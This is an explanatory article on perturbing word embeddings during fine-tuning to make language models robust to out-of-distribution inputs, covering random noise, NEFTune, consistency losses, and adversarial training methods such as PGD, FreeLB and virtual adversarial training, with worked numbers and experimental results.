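# Perturbing word embeddings in training to make language models robust to out-of-distribution inputs

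## What is embedding perturbation, and what counts as an out-of-distribution input?

Embedding perturbation is a technique for training language models. A language model first turns each piece of a text into a list of numbers, a vector called an embedding. The technique shifts these vectors slightly during training to keep the model from depending on the exact form of its training data, so that it can also handle text unlike that data. Researchers call such text out-of-distribution (OOD).

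A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It cuts "The film was not bad." into five words and a full stop. The model stores a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and it replaces each token with its row, which is called the token's word embedding. The embedding does not depend on the rest of the sentence, so "bad" has the same embedding here as in "The weather was bad." The vector for "bad" reflects the "not" in front of it only after later layers of the model mix in information from neighbouring tokens. BERT, a model that Google released in 2018 and that most experiments on this subject use, also adds one vector for the token's position and one for the text segment it belongs to, as Cheng, Liu and colleagues explain in *Posterior Differential Regularization with f-divergence for Improving Model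 Robustness* (2020).

Training usually has two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict missing or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text, which sets the initial values of the embedding table and the layers above it. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a much smaller set of examples for one task, such as a few thousand film reviews marked positive or negative. Perturbation is mostly used in fine-tuning, where the data are few and narrow enough for the model to learn accidental patterns in them. If *e* is the embedding of a token, the model receives either *e* + *δ*, where *δ* is a small vector, or *e* with each coordinate multiplied by a number near 1. The label does not change, so the slightly shifted "not bad" review still counts as positive. A limit on the length of *δ*, or on its largest coordinate, sets the perturbation size. After training, the model runs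 on ordinary embeddings.

### Why move vectors and not words

Someone training an image classifier can crop or darken a photograph of a cat and it will still show a cat, but few changes to text are as safe. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Perturb Word Embeddings for Out-of-distribution QA*, give the example of a passage in which an automatic method replaces the name "Hesburgh" with "Vanroth", which changes the right answer to a question about that person. When they added passages to the training data in which a language model had refilled masked-out words, the share of biomedical questions that BERT answered exactly right fell from 45.3% to 40.0%. Replacing words only with synonyms is safer, but it yields too little variety to help much.

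Perturbing a word's vector allows smaller changes than replacing the word. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens occupies a tiny part of a space with hundreds of dimensions, so a short step away from "bad" usually ends at a point that belongs to no word but is still closest to "bad". Lee and colleagues checked this by multiplying each perturbed vector with every row of the embedding table and taking the word with the highest product. Noise from their method, which learns how far each word may move, almost always led back to the original word, except very early in training. Adversarial noise, which is chosen to make the model fail, led to a different word about 20% of the time. The check is rough because the product favours words with long vectors, but it suggests that a numerically small change may not be small in meaning.

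### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

In-domain accuracy is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. Under label shift, the frequency of each answer changes. Under concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when a once negative word becomes slang for something good, an example from *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025). Embedding perturbation changes the inputs but keeps their original answers, so covariate shift is the only one of the three it could plausibly help with.

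Even covariate shift covers tests that have little in common. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes three lines of research that developed separately, and papers on embedding perturbation use "robustness" for all three.

Domain shift is a natural change of topic, source or style, not one designed to make the inputs difficult for the model. For example, a model learns to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and is then tested on questions about biomedical papers.

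A challenge set, by contrast, is built to expose a known shortcut. In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or leaves it open. Models trained on the usual data tend to answer "true" whenever the two sentences share most of their words. That answer is wrong for the pair "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer", and a challenge set for this shortcut consists of many such pairs.

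A word-substitution attack searches for word replacements that change a model's answer. In a common version, a program deletes each word of a text in turn and ranks the words by how much each deletion lowers the probability of the correct answer. Starting with the top-ranked word, it tries replacements of similar meaning until the model's answer changes or the candidates run out. The search depends on the model's outputs, so different models are tested on different texts.

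Seven datasets recur in the experiments:

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, each answered by a stretch of the paragraph; version 2.0 adds questions without an answer | Training and in-domain test |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions on PubMed articles | Domain shift from SQuAD |
| Adversarial SQuAD | SQuAD paragraphs plus a distracting sentence that shares many words with the question | Challenge set |
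| SST-2 | Short film reviews by experts, positive or negative | Training and in-domain test |
| IMDb | Long film reviews by ordinary viewers | Domain shift from SST-2 |
| MNLI | Premise and hypothesis pairs from several genres | Training and in-domain test |
| HANS | Pairs whose hypothesis contains only words from the premise | Challenge set for MNLI models |

### How the scores work

For classification the score is accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples. Question answering needs two scores, because an answer can be partly right. Exact match counts the answers that agree with the reference answer word for word. F1 gives credit for overlap. It combines precision, the share of the model's words that occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that the model produced:

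F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "Theodore Hesburgh" and the model answers "Father Theodore Hesburgh", exact match is 0, precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. Papers average these scores over all questions and report them on a scale of 0 to 100.

Attacks need a different measure because the final collection contains only texts that fooled the model. The attack success rate is the share of test examples for which the search finds a text that changes the model's answer to a wrong one. Some papers also report how many times the attacker had to query the model. A more robust model has a lower attack success rate and requires more queries.

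With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT-base's scores fall by very different amounts on different out-of-distribution tests. Cheng and colleagues measured an F1 of 76.5 on SQuAD 2.0 and 57.1 on BioASQ. Accuracy fell much less between SST-2 and IMDb, from 92.3% to 87.7%. It fell from 84.5% on MNLI to 58.4% on HANS, which is not far above guessing. On SQuAD, F1 fell from 88.5 on the original questions to 54.0 on the harder version of Adversarial SQuAD.

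However, a change of source does not always lower accuracy. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on inference pairs from telephone conversations. It scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. A gain on such a shift would be little evidence of better robustness, because accuracy had hardly dropped.

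### A gain on one test can be a loss on another

One adversarial variant that Cheng and colleagues tried raised accuracy on HANS from 58.4% to 67.7% but lowered it on IMDb from 87.7% to 86.7%. The loss is small, but a reader who saw only the HANS result would have expected a gain.

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) reports a starker case, from a method that does not change embeddings. The method removes the 90% of a natural language inference training set that simple classifiers find easiest, on the theory that easy examples carry the shortcuts. Average accuracy over ten diagnostic and challenge sets rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but accuracy on test sentences with altered words and characters fell from 79.7% to 64.3%, and in-domain accuracy fell from 89.6% to 62.6%. In question answering, the same kind of filtering lowered exact match on new domains from 32.9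 to 21.4.

Evidence on larger models is more limited. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) found roughly no correlation between the two kinds of robustness in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, a negative one in the 13-billion version, and a positive one in Mixtral, another open model. The OOD data consisted of only 300 product reviews and 100 medical cases, so the differences in sign may be due to chance. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) also makes the general point that progress on one kind of robustness can undermine another, and the filtering result is good evidence for it. Results from one kind of test therefore support claims about only that kind of robustness.

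All of these tests concern OOD generalisation, which means answering unfamiliar inputs correctly. OOD detection means identifying inputs as unfamiliar, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. In *NoiER*, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) fine-tuned BERT to classify tweets about Covid-19. The model classified them well but tended to be more confident about news headlines than about the tweets.

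### Unfamiliar to a model that has read almost everything

For BERT, the fine-tuning set made it clear which inputs were familiar. It is less obvious which inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD) for current large language models, because they have pre-trained on text of nearly every topic and style. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) defines a prompt as OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the prompts used in instruction tuning, the stage in which a pre-trained model learns from examples of instructions and good responses.

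They sorted real prompts to OpenAI's models by date, type of user and place, and tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one portion at a time. For each test, they also tuned a second copy on data that included the portion under test, and GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses. The copy without the matching data lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the portions came from different groups of users. Two equally good copies would each lose half or less. The losing responses were not necessarily bad, since the judge only chose which it preferred, but the results show that models with broad pre-training still benefit substantially from tuning on data similar to the test data. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, likewise describe modern language models as brittle on data unlike their training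 data.

Seegmiller and Preum also criticize earlier evaluations of large models for assuming a shift without measuring it. They measured shift with an overlap score, where values near 0 mean very different collections. Prompts from different periods averaged 0.54, while prompts from different places averaged 0.05. Most direct tests of embedding perturbation date from 2020 to 2022, used BERT or models of similar size, and also assumed a shift between two datasets without measuring it.

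### Where the idea came from

Training with noise predates language models of this kind. Sietsma and Dow reported in 1991 that adding random noise to a neural network's inputs could improve its results on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, explained this by showing that training with small noise that averages zero has the same effect as adding a penalty to the training error. The penalty grows with the variance of the noise and with the squared slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, so training favours functions that change little when the input changes little. Noise therefore acts as a regulariser, the general term for a method that reduces overfitting.

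*Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step, which keeps units from depending too closely on one another. Applied to the embedding layer, dropout is a crude embedding perturbation because it sets random coordinates to zero.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought adversarial perturbations to text. Adversarial training had worked on images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts. Because words can't change this way, the researchers perturbed the word embeddings instead. They also rescaled the embeddings to a fixed spread, since the model could otherwise have made the perturbations insignificant by learning very large embeddings. When trained and tested on IMDb reviews, their recurrent network had an error rate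 of 7.39% with dropout alone, 7.20% with random noise on the labelled reviews and 6.21% with adversarial perturbations. A variant that also used unlabelled reviews reduced the error rate to 5.91%.

Adversarial training also changed the embedding table. With dropout alone, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", presumably because the two words fit into the same sentences. After adversarial training it was the nineteenth. However, the experiments measured in-domain error, and Miyato and colleagues offered the method only as a regulariser. They reasoned that it was not a defence against attackers, who type words, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word. Later researchers hoped that the method would also help with unfamiliar text.

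Methods since then fall into three families. Random perturbation training samples noise without using the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are. Learned perturbation trains a small additional network to set how much noise each word receives. Adversarial training searches for the perturbation within a size limit that raises the loss the most, then trains the model on it.

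## How is random noise added to embeddings during training?

Random perturbation training adds only a few lines to an ordinary fine-tuning program. Suppose the next training example is the review "The film was not bad." with the label "positive". The program looks up the embeddings of the six tokens, which in the smaller version of BERT are vectors of 768 numbers each. It draws a random number for each of the 4,608 coordinates, multiplies these random numbers by a factor that sets the perturbation size, and combines the result with the embeddings. The model computes its output probabilities from the altered vectors. The program then calculates the loss from those probabilities and the label, and adjusts the model's weights, including the embedding table, to reduce it.

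The program draws new noise each time an example comes up, so a model that goes through the data three times trains on three different versions of the review. The program does not store the noise in the embedding table.

### Adding, multiplying and zeroing

The simplest recipe adds a step of fixed length in a random direction:

δ = c · u / ‖u‖, with u drawn from N(0, I)

Here *u* is a vector of independent draws from the standard normal distribution, and ‖*u*‖ is its length. Dividing by the length leaves only a direction, and *c* sets how far the embedding moves. Cheng and colleagues moved every token by *c* = 0.001, a very small step given that BERT's word embeddings have lengths on the order of 1. Many programs skip the division, which makes little difference because the length of a vector of 768 normal draws varies by only about 3%.

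Multiplicative noise multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by its own random number *z*:

z ~ N(1, (1 − p) / p)

The variance comes from dropout. Ordinary dropout keeps each coordinate with probability *p* and divides it by *p* to compensate for the dropped ones, so the multiplier is 1/*p* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. This multiplier has mean 1 and variance (1 − *p*)/*p*. Gaussian dropout replaces it with a normally distributed multiplier that has the same mean and variance. If *p* = 0.9, the variance is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the noise typically moves an embedding by a third of its length, hundreds of times further than the fixed step of 0.001.

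Lee and colleagues use *p* in two ways. They define it as the probability of keeping a value when they derive the formula, but their list of baselines calls it the dropout probability and sets it to 0.1. Putting 0.1 into the formula would give a variance of 9, enough noise to overwhelm the embedding. They almost certainly dropped 10% of values and kept 90%.

Additive noise moves every word embedding by about the same distance, so a model can reduce the noise's relative effect by learning longer embeddings. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their embeddings to prevent this. Multiplicative noise moves longer embeddings further, so lengthening them does not reduce its relative effect.

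Word dropout is much coarser because it sets the whole vectors of randomly chosen tokens to zero, for example one token in ten. If it removes "not" from the review "The film was not bad", the remaining words are "The film was bad", but the label is still "positive". Lee and colleagues point out that in question answering, the answer may depend on the missing word.

A zero vector also makes it obvious that something is missing. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared two kinds of token noise in pre-training. Replacing 15% of tokens with random ones gave a validation loss of 3.841, against 3.910 for masking 15%. The suggested reason is that the model must work out from context which tokens are wrong, whereas a mask marks the gap. Word dropout also marks the gap, but the experiment did not test it.

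### Training on the label or on agreement

Once the program has a noisy copy of an example, it can use the copy in two ways. One is to treat it as another training example with the same label, so that the loss is L(f(x + δ), y). Here *x* stands for the embeddings of the whole text, *f* for the model's output probabilities and *y* for the label. The other is to keep the ordinary loss on the clean text and add a consistency loss, a penalty for answering the two copies differently:

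L(f(x), y) + a · D(f(x), f(x + δ))

*D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are, and the weight *a* sets how much this difference counts. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 on the clean copy of a positive review and 0.8 on the noisy copy. The label loss pushes the 0.8 towards 1, while the consistency loss pushes the two probabilities together. If the model gave 0.3 on both copies, the consistency loss would be zero even though the answer is wrong, and only the label loss would correct it.

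Because the consistency loss does not need the label, it also works on unlabelled text. Cheng and colleagues removed half of the labels from MNLI and used the unlabelled half only for the consistency loss. With random noise, accuracy rose from 82.7% to between 83.6% and 83.8%, compared with 84.5% for ordinary training on all the labels. However, the usual choices of *D* compare probabilities, so they do not apply to tasks where the answer is a single number, such as a similarity score.

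Keeping the clean copy in the loss also matters. Lee and colleagues trained on the labels of both copies. When they removed the clean one, exact match on biomedical questions fell from 40.4 to 37.9 for ELECTRA-small, a model smaller than BERT. This was the largest drop from any part they removed or altered. However, their noise came from a trained network, and sampled noise might behave differently.

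The two losses can also be combined. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Breast Cancer Radiotherapy Planning via LMMs with Consistency Embedding*, fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 to suggest treatment from a patient's clinical note. The model trained on notes collected from the clinic but would be used on notes written by another model. They trained it to predict the labels from noisy copies of the notes and added a penalty for differences in meaning between its outputs for the noisy and clean copies. They stopped the penalty's gradient at the clean output so that this output served as a fixed target. Otherwise, the model could reduce the penalty by making its clean outputs worse.

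### How to measure disagreement

*D* is most often the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. The table shows it and three related measures for a clean output *p* that assigns 0.9 to "positive" and 0.1 to "negative". In one column, the noise lowers "positive" slightly, to 0.8. In the other, it lowers "positive" to 0.001, which almost completely reverses the answer.

| Divergence | Formula | "Positive" falls to 0.8 | "Positive" falls to 0.001 |
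|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ) | 0.037 | 5.89 |
| Symmetric KL | KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) | 0.081 | 8.18 |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m), where m = (p + q) / 2 | 0.010 | 0.52 |
| Squared Hellinger | Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² | 0.020 | 1.31 |

KL divergence is not symmetric. It is large when the noisy output *q* gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the clean output, and it has no upper limit. Symmetric KL adds the divergence in the other direction. Jensen-Shannon cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, and squared Hellinger cannot exceed 2, so a few badly disrupted examples cannot dominate training.

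For small changes the choice matters much less. Cheng and colleagues treat these measures as members of one family, the f-divergences:

D(f(x + δ), f(x)) = Σ fᵢ(x) · g(fᵢ(x + δ) / fᵢ(x))

The function *g* is convex, with g(1) = 0, so identical outputs incur no penalty. They show that for small noise, every divergence in the family is approximately the same expression times a constant. In the table's third column, the values for KL, symmetric KL, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger are in a ratio of roughly 4 : 8 : 1 : 2. Replacing KL with Jensen-Shannon therefore has about the same effect as dividing the weight *a* by four. This fits their results with random noise, where KL, Jensen-Shannon and squared Hellinger differed by at most 0.6 points on each of four in-domain tests.

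The shared expression also divides the squared change in each answer's probability by that probability, so a shift of 0.01 is penalized eighteen times as heavily for an answer with probability 0.05 as for one with probability 0.9. Penalizing the model's sensitivity without this weighting lowered F1 on SQuAD 2.0 from 76.5 to 74.2.

### R3F and RAPT: consistency without a search

SMART, an adversarial method from 2019, searches for the perturbation within a size limit that changes the model's output the most, and then penalizes that change. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, removed the search and sampled the noise instead. Their method, R3F, minimizes

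L(f(x), y) + λ · [KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + KL(f(x + δ), f(x))]

Each coordinate of the noise δ comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ or from a uniform distribution between −σ and σ. "Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse" sets σ to 0.00001 throughout and tests values of the penalty weight λ from 0.1 to 5 for classification and from 0.001 to 0.1 for summarization. The paper mainly aims to stop fine-tuning from eroding the general-purpose representations that a model learns in pre-training, a problem called representational collapse. A variant, R4F, also rescales the weights of the added classification layer so that the layer cannot magnify changes in its input.

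The noise in R3F may be too small to matter. Aghajanyan and colleagues also trained with dropout at a rate of 0.1, which by default switches off different units in the clean and noisy passes. This changes the output far more than noise of 0.00001 does. Unless the code reuses the same dropout pattern, the consistency loss mostly measures how sensitive the model is to dropout. Comparing R3F with standard fine-tuning cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of dropout.

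Pereira, Taya and Kobayashi (2021), in *Multi-Layer Random Perturbation Training for Improving Model Generalization*, kept the KL consistency loss but changed where the noise is added. For each batch, their method, RAPT, picks one of BERT's first three layers at random and adds noise to that layer's output for every token. They hoped that noise at different depths would produce more varied examples. The change made little difference on GLUE, a collection of language understanding tasks, where average scores were within 0.2 points of those with noise on the embeddings alone.

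RAPT's noise is also far larger. The program divides the noise by its largest coordinate and multiplies it by η, which Pereira and colleagues mostly set between 1.5 and 2.5. In one example, noise lowered the cosine similarity between the vectors for "country" and "countries" from 0.40 to 0.31, and the similarities between "country" and its other neighbours fell by similar proportions. If the noise points in a random direction, a drop of about a fifth means that the noise is roughly three quarters as long as the vector it is added to. SMART's perturbation left the similarities almost unchanged, and enlarging it reduced accuracy. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the intermediate layers tolerate noise better than the embedding layer does.

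### NEFTune's scaling rule

The best-known recipe for large language models is NEFTune, which Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *NEFTune* for instruction tuning. It uses only the label loss on the noisy copy. The program draws a number ε between −1 and 1 for each coordinate, with every value equally likely, and scales it by the length of the text:

x′ = x + (α / √(L · d)) · ε

*L* is the number of tokens in the sequence, *d* is the number of coordinates in each embedding, and α is a setting that Jain and colleagues tried at 5, 10 and 15. When a batch contains sequences of different lengths, the program computes the factor separately for each sequence.

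The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 4,096 coordinates per token, so for a sequence of 512 tokens, L · d is 2,097,152, and its square root is about 1,448. With α = 5, the scaling factor is 5 / 1,448, or about 0.0035, which is the most any coordinate can move. A uniform draw between −1 and 1 has an average square of 1/3, so one token's noise has a typical length of 0.0035 × √(4,096 / 3), or about 0.13. For the whole sequence, the typical length is α/√3, or about 2.9.

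The rule fixes the total size of the noise across a sequence, so each token in a shorter text receives more noise. The noise vector added to each token has a typical length of α / √(3L), which does not depend on *d*. With α = 5, this length is 0.13 in a 512-token sequence and 0.41 in a 50-token sequence. Jain and colleagues took the scaling from adversarial training and did not present it as a theory of how much noise a word can tolerate.

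At least one later paper misprints the rule. *Beyond Fine-tuning* (Christophe, Raha and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models for medicine, puts α under the square root, as √(α / (L · d)). With α = 5 this gives 0.0015 per coordinate instead of 0.0035, and a reader who copied the formula would need α = 25 to reproduce the original noise. The error may be only in the printed formula, since the code could still use the original.

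Jain and colleagues found that uniform noise worked slightly better than Gaussian noise. Yadav (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Noisy Embedding Techniques in Instruction Finetuning*, attributed this to the length of the noise. The average square of a standard normal draw is 1, compared with 1/3 for a uniform draw between −1 and 1, so Gaussian noise with the same α is √3 times as long. Dividing the Gaussian noise by √3 removed the gap. When ChatGPT compared Llama 2's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2 won 62.6% of comparisons after training with uniform or rescaled Gaussian noise, and 60.9% with the longer Gaussian noise. The test has only 805 prompts, so this difference could be chance. Either way, there is no good evidence that the shape of the noise matters once its length is the same.

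Yadav's method, SymNoise, sets each coordinate of the noise to plus or minus the same value. It trains the model on two copies of each example, one with the noise added to the embeddings and one with the same noise subtracted. The aim is for the model to respond similarly to both.

### What the noise costs

A forward pass computes the model's output, and a backward pass computes how each weight should change. Noise takes almost no time to generate, so the added training time depends on how many copies of the text go through the model.

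| Training step | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1 | 1 |
| Label loss on the noisy copy only (NEFTune) | 1 | 1 |
| Label loss on two copies (Lee and colleagues, SymNoise) | 2 | 2 |
| Consistency loss with sampled noise (R3F, RAPT) | 2 | 1, through both copies |
| Adversarial search with one step (SMART) | 2 | 2 |

Yadav describes SymNoise as needing no additional computation, but its second copy doubles the batch. The figures for the last two rows come from Aghajanyan and colleagues, who count a backward pass as two forward passes. An ordinary step therefore takes 3 units, R3F takes 4 and one-step SMART takes at least 6. This understates the compute that the consistency methods need, because a backward pass through two copies takes about twice as much as an ordinary one.

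Measured differences in training time are smaller. Pereira and colleagues trained BERT on eight language understanding tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning took 70 minutes per task on average. RAPT, which adds random noise, took 87 minutes (about 25% longer), and SMART, which uses an adversarial search, took 111 (59% longer). Their batches were small for the GPU they used, so the second copy may have used idle capacity.

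### Too little noise and too much

Noise that is too weak gives results close to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Rounding may even remove it completely. In a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 0.05 are about 0.00003 apart, so adding 0.00001 often leaves the value unchanged.

Noise of a useful size makes the training data harder to memorize. Jain and colleagues tuned Llama 2 on one instruction dataset with and without NEFTune, then measured the loss with no noise added. The NEFTune model had a clearly higher loss on that dataset but a slightly lower loss on a second dataset that neither model had trained on. The lower loss on the second dataset suggests that the higher training loss came from reduced memorization and not from the model learning less overall.

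Too much noise moves some words' embeddings closer to other words. Jain and colleagues added noise to 5,200 training examples and looked up the nearest word to each altered vector. They found no changed words for α up to 15, but some for α of 25 and above. In *Retro-li* (2024), a study of a small language model that retrieves related passages, the embeddings had about 158 times the power of the noise at α = 5 and 18 times at α = 15. Since power is proportional to the square of length, the noise grew from about 8% to about 24% of the embeddings' length. The best results came from α = 10 with noise on the retrieved passages only, but the noise did not help the model cope with the imprecise search hardware that the researchers wanted to use.

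Token noise also works best at an intermediate level. In the pre-training experiment with random replacement, changing 15% of tokens helped more than changing 5% or 30%. The best size for embedding noise probably depends on the task and the model, and tuning on in-domain data may not find the best size for unfamiliar text. Cheng and colleagues fixed the noise at 0.001 and chose the weight *a* by in-domain scores. This keeps the OOD test fair, but a different setting might have done better on it.

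Direction, as well as size, limits the effect of random noise. Miyato and colleagues point out that in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction in which the loss rises fastest. For a 768-dimensional embedding, the cosine between the two is typically about 0.04, so a small random step changes the loss by only about 4% as much as an equally long step in the worst direction. The random step is also as likely to lower the loss as to raise it.

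## How does adversarial training choose the perturbation?

Adversarial training calculates the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves the embeddings that way. The backward pass can compute how the loss responds to each coordinate of the embeddings, just as it does for the weights. The list of these responses is the gradient *g*. For a small perturbation *δ*, a first-order expansion predicts the new loss:

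L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ

The product g · δ equals the length of *g* times the length of *δ* times the cosine of the angle between them. If *δ* has length *c*, the product is largest when *δ* points exactly along *g*:

δ = c · g / |g|, which raises the loss by c · |g|

Miyato and colleagues used this single step when they brought adversarial training to text.

### The worst direction against a random one

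Suppose instead that δ = c · u, where *u* is a random unit vector in *n* dimensions. The loss then changes by c · (g · u), which is zero on average. The squared coordinates of *u* add up to 1, so each averages 1/n, and so does the square of *u*'s component along *g*. A typical random step therefore changes the loss by about c · |g| / √n. For a single embedding with 768 coordinates, √n is about 28, so the worst step changes the loss about 28 times as much as a typical random one.

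The gap is wider when the size limit applies to a whole text, as it usually does. The six tokens of "The film was not bad." have 4,608 coordinates in total, so the ratio is 68. In the IMDb experiments of Miyato and colleagues, an average review had 239 words with 256 coordinates each, so the ratio is about 250.

The linear effect of random noise cancels when averaged over many draws, and the remaining effect depends on the average curvature of the loss over all directions. One steep direction among thousands hardly affects that average. In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) argue that random noise smooths the model equally in all directions and can leave it exposed in the direction where it is most sensitive.

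### The min-max objective

The first-order formula holds only for small steps, because the gradient changes as the embeddings move. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore stated the goal without the approximation. They worked on images, but the formula carries over to embeddings:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

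Here *θ* stands for the model's weights and *ε* for the perturbation size. The inner maximization finds the worst perturbation for each example, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights so that this perturbation does little harm. If the program found the true inner maximum for an example and that maximum was small, no perturbation within the limit could fool the model on that example.

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, split the inner part into two terms:

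L(f(x), y) + max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(f(x + δ), y) − L(f(x), y) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second is the most that a perturbation can add to it. A model can reduce the total by answering clean texts better, by becoming less sensitive to perturbations, or both. Higher accuracy after adversarial training therefore does not by itself show that the model has become less sensitive.

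### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the exact inner maximum for a neural network, so the program approaches it in steps. The usual procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), although the search for the perturbation climbs the loss:

1. Draw a small random perturbation *δ* for the whole text.
2. Run the model on x + δ, and use a backward pass to compute the gradient *g* of the loss with respect to *δ*.
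3. Take a step of length *α* along the gradient: δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖.
4. If *δ* is now longer than *ε*, shrink it to length *ε*. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the program has taken *K* steps.
6. Hold *δ* fixed and change the weights to reduce the loss on x + δ.

An example with two coordinates shows why the program recomputes the gradient after each step. Let the step size α be 0.1 and the maximum length ε be 0.15, and start from zero. If the gradient points along (0.6, 0.8), the first step leads to (0.06, 0.08). If the gradient there points along (1, 0), the second step leads to (0.16, 0.08), which has length 0.18, so the projection shrinks it to (0.134, 0.067). A single step of length 0.15 along the first gradient would have ended at (0.09, 0.12), where the loss is probably lower.

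If the limit applies to the largest coordinate instead of the length, the projection clips each coordinate to ±ε. Mądry and colleagues used this limit and moved every coordinate by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Yi and colleagues instead used the raw gradient in step 3. Their step sizes vary widely because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident in the correct answer. In a classifier with two answers, the gradient is about fifty times smaller when the correct answer has probability 0.99 than when it has probability 0.5, other things being equal. Dividing the gradient by its length makes the step the same size however confident the model is.

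The search could stop at a poor local maximum, so Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The end points lay far apart but had very similar loss values, with no outliers. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) ran a smaller test on text with RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and found that 100 random starts led to almost the same increase in loss. Neither test rules out rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

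Step 6 holds *δ* fixed, although a change in the weights would also change the worst *δ*. Danskin's theorem justifies this. At a maximum, a slight shift in *δ* does not change the loss to first order, so the gradient computed with *δ* held fixed is correct. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but PGD finds only an approximate maximum.

### FreeLB: training on every step of the search

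Ordinary PGD needs *K* forward and backward passes before it changes any weight. Each of these backward passes could also supply the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost, but PGD discards it. FreeLB, short for "free large-batch", keeps these gradients and averages them:

weight gradient = (1/K) · Σ ∇θ L(f(x + δₜ), y), for t = 0 to K − 1

After *K* passes, FreeLB updates the weights once, as if it had trained on a batch *K* times as large. FreeAT, an earlier method for images, updates the weights after every step. Zhu and colleagues point out that FreeAT therefore applies each perturbation to a model that has changed since the perturbation was computed.

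FreeLB sums the gradients from the random starting point *δ₀* up to the second-to-last perturbation. It computes the last perturbation but never trains on it. With three steps, a third of each update comes from random noise, whose typical length is ε/√3, or 58% of the limit, and another third comes from a point one step away. FreeLB thus mixes random and adversarial training, and is milder than the min-max objective suggests. Unlike the method of Miyato and colleagues, it does not include the unperturbed input in the loss.

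Dropout complicates the search because it changes the network slightly at every step. FreeLB draws one dropout pattern per example and keeps it for all steps. On RTE, a small textual inference dataset, this raised RoBERTa's median accuracy from 87.1% to 88.1%, a difference smaller than the variation between random seeds. The gain was larger on a test of grammatical judgement.

FreeLB remains a common point of comparison. In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, a study of defences for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran it with three steps of size 0.025 to 0.15 and a limit of 0.15 to 0.6 on the perturbation to the whole text.

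### Attacking the model's own prediction

PGD and FreeLB need the correct label to compute the loss. Virtual adversarial training replaces the label with the model's current prediction and searches for the perturbation that changes this prediction the most:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

It then trains the model to reduce that divergence, using a consistency loss at the worst perturbation instead of a random one. The method is called "virtual" because the model supplies the labels itself.

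The search starts from a tiny random vector because the divergence is at its minimum of zero at the clean text, so its gradient there is also zero and gives no direction. The gradient at the random starting point is approximately the random vector multiplied by the matrix of curvatures, which stretches it most along the most sensitive direction. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a start at (1, 1) becomes (10, 1), which is already close to the worst direction. One round is usually enough, and Miyato, Maeda and colleagues put the total computation at no more than three times that of ordinary training.

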